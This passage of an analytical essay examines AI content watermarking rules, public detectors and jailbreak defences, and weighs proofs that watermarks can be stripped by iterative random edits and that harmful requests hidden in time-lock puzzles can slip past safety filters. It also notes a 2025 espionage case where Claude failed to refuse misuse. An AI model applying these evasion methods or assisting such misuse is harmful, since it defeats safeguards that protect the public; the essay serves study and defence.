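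The guidelines also require companies to update their methods as the technology improves, so the EU has already adopted something like the gradual approach that Microsoft recommends. The code accepts a single layer of marking for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and requires no watermark on very short text.

The criticism is more persuasive when applied to particular requirements. Under the code, marks should survive ordinary changes, including cropping, compression, printing, scanning, paraphrasing and replacing words. Google's image watermark survived nearly all the ordinary edits in the company's own tests, so the requirement seems reasonable for many edits to pictures. It seems less reasonable for text, since OpenAI's detector missed most watermarked passages once a quarter of the words had changed. OpenAI can comply with such a weak watermark only if regulators accept that nothing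 much better is feasible.

The feasibility clauses therefore protect companies from impossible demands, but they make it hard to know what the law guarantees. Because marks must be "robust", a reader might reasonably expect them to survive paraphrasing. In practice, the standard will depend on what regulators accept, and they have had little time to decide.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that if the whole industry adopted Microsoft's recommendations, it would be significantly harder to deceive the public. He expects sophisticated attackers to get around the tools, but thinks the tools would still stop much misleading content. This supports requiring marks, provided that people don't treat them as proof.

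### Do visible labels invite forgery?

Young and colleagues believe attacks on visible marks are inevitable and recommend a standard design that people around the world would interpret the same way. A standard label is easier to recognise, but forgers also need to copy only one design. The EU's code includes an icon for labelling AI content, which is publicly available because companies need to be able to download it. People who want to put it on real footage can therefore download it too.

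The evidence that *mandatory* labels cause forgery is weak. People were adding Sora's logo, which OpenAI used voluntarily, to real videos in 2025, before either law applied. An official icon might be more persuasive than a company's logo, particularly once people are used to seeing it on genuine deepfakes. But people may start to ignore the icon if they often see it misused. No published figures show which effect is larger.

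California's law does not make visible AI labels compulsory, since users can decline them. The EU does require them for deepfakes, but the obligation falls on the businesses and professionals who publish the content. According to Hamit, Google warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. This could happen even if every label were genuine.

### The detector that everyone can use

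A hidden mark is of little use to the public if nobody outside the company can check it. The European Commission therefore treats marking and detection as parts of one obligation, so a company that provides only the mark doesn't comply. But a public detector also helps forgers test and improve their forgeries.

To address this risk, the European Commission's code requires companies to protect the detector with good cybersecurity practices where uncontrolled access could endanger the watermark. The code encourages limits on how quickly or how often people can use the detector, such as the daily limits on Google's site.

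However, the code also requires companies to give fact-checkers, journalists, researchers, universities and several other groups free access with no limit on the number of requests. These groups have good reasons to check thousands of files, but a forger who stole one of their accounts or posed as a researcher could make just as many checks. Companies would have to rely on verifying these users and noticing suspicious behaviour.

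The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts on the grounds that the results may be unreliable. For forgery, the findings of Milis and colleagues suggest that the amount of detail in a detector's answer may matter more than who receives it. Detectors that show where AI changed a picture could therefore help forgers as well as honest viewers. The code suggests giving different users different levels of detail.

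In the guidelines, the Commission's longer-term aim is to have standard detectors that anyone can build into their own software, ideally without sending files to a company's server. This already works for signed metadata, but most watermark detectors contain secrets that would help a forger, and companies can't limit how often someone runs a detector on their own computer. Companies may run their own watermark detectors online until there is a secure standard alternative.

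Signatories have less time to make their detectors work together, which they must do by 2 February 2027. They could use a shared service, for example, or a public signpost in each file that identifies the right detector. Journalists could then check a picture without visiting every company's site. But a shared service would also let a forger test one picture against several companies' watermarks at once, unless it limited requests as carefully as the separate sites do.

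## Are these weaknesses a sign of early products, or are they built in?

Each explanation is right about some of the weaknesses. Easy jailbreaks and many successful forgeries reflect work that companies haven't done yet. Watermark removal and expert jailbreaks look more permanent. Researchers have proved that perfect protection is impossible under certain assumptions, but none of the proofs shows that attacks must stay easy.

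A protection is immature if its developer could make it much stronger with known methods or ordinary further research. A weakness is built in if it would remain after all such improvements because it follows from how the method works. A product is no longer early, in the sense used here, once someone has tested it against adaptive attacks, but its protections can still be immature if the company does little about the results.

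### The case for immaturity

The nature of language models doesn't fully explain jailbreaks, because models of similar ability are not equally easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58, but found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defence, and partly to which systems they choose to give the best safeguards. Some weaknesses can be explained without a theorem. UK AISI found that some systems fell to basic, publicly available jailbreaks, and that some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

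Many of the better defences are also public. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers, so a competitor whose model can be jailbroken with a $58 search could build something similar. It would probably stop most ready-made jailbreaks, as the classifiers did in Anthropic's own tests, but it would be less effective against experts. There seems to be no published test of how much of the gap between companies this would close.

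The institutions that make other technologies safer are new in generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. No standardised outside audit checks whether companies follow these frameworks, which typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that aviation and nuclear power use. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark dates only from October 2026, and some large companies still exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

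Some watermark failures look like ordinary design mistakes too. Amazon's Titan marked a whole photograph after a small edit, and Nikon's camera signed a picture it hadn't taken. In laboratory tests, simply using several watermark keys instead of one stopped most forgeries of certain kinds.

The history of machine learning gives less reason for optimism. Researchers showed in 2013 that changes too small to see could make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and the field still has no general fix. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) cites research suggesting that making a model more robust may make it less accurate. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers train models against known attacks and attackers find new ones. In one project, members of the public submitted over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

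### The proof about removing watermarks

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, it is impossible to make a "strong" watermark, meaning one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the content noticeably worse. The proof covers text, pictures and any other generated content. The attacker doesn't need the watermark key or even to know which method the provider uses.

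The first assumption is that the attacker can judge an answer's quality, meaning how well it responds to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough. These changes must also be able to turn any good answer, step by step, into any other.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A usable detector rarely reports a watermark in unmarked content, so for any given key, most of the possible good answers count as unmarked.
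2. The attacker starts with a marked answer, makes a small change, and keeps it only if the quality hasn't dropped.
3. After enough repetitions, the result is close to a random pick from the good answers. It no longer depends on where the attacker started, so it doesn't depend on the key either.
4. The detector therefore treats it like any other unmarked answer, and almost always finds nothing.

In the simplest version of the proof, every small change preserves quality, and

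P(detector finds nothing) ≥ (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)

Here *e* is the detector's false positive rate and *d* measures how much the result still depends on the starting point. If both are 1%, the attack works at least 98% of the time. The general version guarantees success only about (1 − *e*)/2 of the time, because it assumes the method works when the starting answer is at least median quality. If half the changes damage the answer, the attacker needs about twice as many tries.

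The final answer can differ in meaning from the original. A student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The second assumption is harder to satisfy when someone wants to keep a particular picture recognisable, because far fewer versions are acceptable.

The best reason to think the weakness is built in is that adding a watermark and removing it both require content with many acceptable versions. When a request has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations, even a small change would reduce the quality. But the provider can't hide a watermark in that answer either, because the model has no choices to make.

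Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on three text watermarks. The average z-scores, which had ranged from 3.5 to 8.2, fell to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to be detected at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the altered texts only slightly lower than the originals. The method also worked on two image watermarks, though Zhang and colleagues call those results preliminary.

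Two years later, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They took two answers to the same request, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the changes had erased all trace of the starting point, the model could only have guessed. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests.

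Judging quality was difficult too. The best automated judge scored 77.4 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human reviewers, and its mistakes accumulate over hundreds of changes. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. After people rejected the texts whose quality had declined, only 10.5% counted as successes. The best combination of attack and watermark reached 49%.

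Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that good answers may form separate "islands". Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits would probably produce some very bad stories along the way. If so, small edits can't connect every good answer to every other, and the proof doesn't apply as it stands.

These results show that the theorem's assumptions were too generous about what the tools of 2025 could do. They don't refute the theorem, which holds only when its assumptions do. The results cover three text watermarks and rely on ten volunteer reviewers, and models much better than the automated judges have since appeared. Zhang and colleagues expected this kind of progress to help attackers more than defenders, since a more capable model is also a better judge. Most people who want to remove a text watermark don't need this method anyway, because having another model rephrase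 the text often works.

### The proof about filters

The second result concerns safety classifiers that check a prompt before it reaches the model. A provider normally wants such a classifier to use much less computing power than the model, because it has to check every request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference can allow harmful prompts to get past any such classifier.

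They use a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation. The classic version starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*:

f(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

As far as anyone knows, a person who has only *n* and *r* must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they chose *n* as the product of two secret primes. For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, *n* is 77. Starting from 2, squaring ten times and dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows the primes can work out that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Since 1,024 leaves 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2^4, which is 16. With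 a very large *n* and billions of squarings, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

The proof combines such a puzzle with the randomness in generated text:

1. A program that writes varied, harmless prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. Someone who knows the program can recover those numbers from the finished text.
2. The attacker replaces the random numbers with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the key. Both look random, so the text still reads like an ordinary harmless prompt.
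3. A filter that has to finish well before anyone could solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one. To block it, the filter would have to block harmless prompts as well.
4. The model has more time. It recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, reads the request and obeys it.

The last step is the weak one, because Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist. They do this by constructing one that decodes hidden requests and obeys them, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Ordinary chatbots aren't built to recover hidden numbers from the wording of a prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every model, or any particular commercial one, is impossible to guard with a filter.

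Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. People had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity until thieves exploited it to steal over $60 million in 2016. Some evidence from AI supports this too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), researchers inspired by the proof soon got disguised requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots. But the magazine also concludes that there will always be a way through any filter, which is more than the theorem proves.

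The theorem also applies only to filters that work from outside the model. A probe like Anthropic's reads the model's internal activity, so it may detect a request after the model has decoded it. The model can also refuse at that point. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence, which amounts to an argument for building more of the protection into the model. A provider could also pay for a filter as powerful as the model, but would then need to ensure that the filter was trustworthy.

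A second theorem in the paper describes models whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The theorem applies when harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It is little help to someone who wants plain instructions for making a weapon, because a filter can recognise those.

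The paper also connects jailbreaks to watermarks. Some providers might use a filter that rewords suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewording, an attacker can hide a harmful request that survives it too. Progress on robust text watermarks would therefore undermine this kind of safeguard.

### What the proofs leave open

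A third proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), has had more publicity. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced in June 2026 that the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them.

The formal argument seems to support less than that. Its unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. A filter that blocked every prompt would be perfectly secure, though useless. A valid proof therefore has to assume that the filter lets ordinary requests through, as Ball and colleagues do. *The Defense Trilemma* makes a similar assumption about defences that rewrite prompts before the model sees them, and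 also assumes that these defences treat similar prompts similarly.

Even a sound proof of this kind gives little information about how often a defence fails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states that its theorem, which involves infinitely many errors, sets no minimum for the average error rate and doesn't determine how likely or costly an attack is. Errors can be infinite in number and still very rare, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a billion but they make up only one in every billion whole numbers.

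Vassilev's paper contains a better argument for a built-in weakness, and it requires no advanced mathematics. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, a student's question about cryptography, or preparation for a robbery. The words are the same in each case, so a filter that sees only the words can't tell the cases apart, however powerful it is. Verified access can reduce the problem.

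The watermark proof covers removal but not forgery. Because most good content is unmarked, small random changes lead from marked content to unmarked content, but they would almost never turn an unmarked photograph into a marked one. A forger has to learn or copy the pattern, and a provider can make that harder.

Digital signatures can go further, but they either fail after any edit or are easier to move to other content. Zhang and colleagues recommend cryptography for establishing where content came from. They also think weak watermarks are useful against people who make little effort, and for keeping AI-generated text out of training data.

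### The comparison with ordinary computer security

Banks rely on ordinary software even though it has always had flaws. They limit transfers, watch for unusual payments and keep backups because they expect some attacks to succeed. On this third view, whether anyone can break a safeguard or watermark matters less than whether anything important depends on it alone.

Vassilev argues for this approach in the NIST announcement. Attackers of well-defended software often need a zero-day, a flaw that nobody else knows about, and finding one has often taken the resources of a state. Vassilev wants AI developers to make finding a new jailbreak similarly hard, so that it takes more resources than attackers have. Developers would need to search constantly for new attacks, update their systems continually, and plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

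The comparison with conventional software is only partly reassuring. Conventional programs usually accept input in a restricted form, but a chatbot accepts anything people can express in language, which gives attackers many more ways to disguise a request. A software patch can permanently fix a particular flaw, whereas retraining a model can weaken its defences elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, reported worse jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can patch a downloaded model or a watermarked picture that is already in circulation.

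Attackers can also share the cost. A jailbreak that took $14,000 to find costs each user $14 if a thousand people use it. Making jailbreaks expensive to find therefore protects people only if the company also notices and blocks them quickly.

Bengio and colleagues call current safeguards "useful but imperfect" and suggest that preventing some harms may require combining them. Combining safeguards that share a weakness adds little protection, but safeguards outside the AI system are more likely to fail independently. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a dangerous virus may still have to get past a DNA supplier's screening. A newsroom that finds an AI watermark in a photograph can ask the photographer for the original.

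UK AISI adds a reason to value even temporary protection. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so a dangerous ability will eventually appear in models with poor safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point and give others time to prepare, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer may be short, since UK AISI estimated in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

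### Testing the three views

The views differ in what they predict:

| View | Cost of attacks over time | Success of the best attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Immature | Rises as companies invest | Eventually stops |
| Built in | Not determined | Continues, whatever companies spend |
| Useful in combination | Rises if companies keep searching and repairing | Continues, but does less harm |

For jailbreaks, the evidence supports the first half of the immaturity view. The expert time needed to jailbreak a leading model for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between the two models that UK AISI compared. Bengio and colleagues also report, based on developers' own figures, that prompt injection success rates fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. There has been less progress where companies can't enforce their safeguards. Davies estimated in December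 2025 that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

It is less clear whether jailbreaking is still getting harder. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, but those results can't be added to the earlier trend because the tests concerned cyberattacks and the testers had inside information.

Nothing in the record suggests that the best attackers will soon stop succeeding. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. We would expect that result if the weaknesses were built in, but also from a few years of tests on immature products. The theorems don't settle the question either, because they rely on time-lock puzzles, and people jailbreak real models by much simpler means.

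The evidence better supports the view that the weaknesses of text watermarks are built in. Three years after Zhang and colleagues' proof, OpenAI's watermark still didn't survive moderate editing, even though the company had strong reason to improve it before the EU's deadline. For images, by contrast, Google's investment produced a watermark that survives nearly all ordinary edits. No comparable series of tests shows whether *deliberate* removal from images has become harder.

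Of these weaknesses, forgery looks the most like a sign of an early product. After Amazon fixed the flaw that had let researchers copy its watermark from a single edited photograph, the next published attack cost about $200. That was more than the earlier attack cost, but it would hardly deter a propagandist.

The third view is the hardest to test because it is about harm, which nobody measures well. The espionage campaign of September 2025 partly supports it. Anthropic's monitoring detected misuse that Claude had failed to refuse, which probably limited the damage but came too late to prevent it. In the Mexican case, an outside company exposed the hacker only after the theft.
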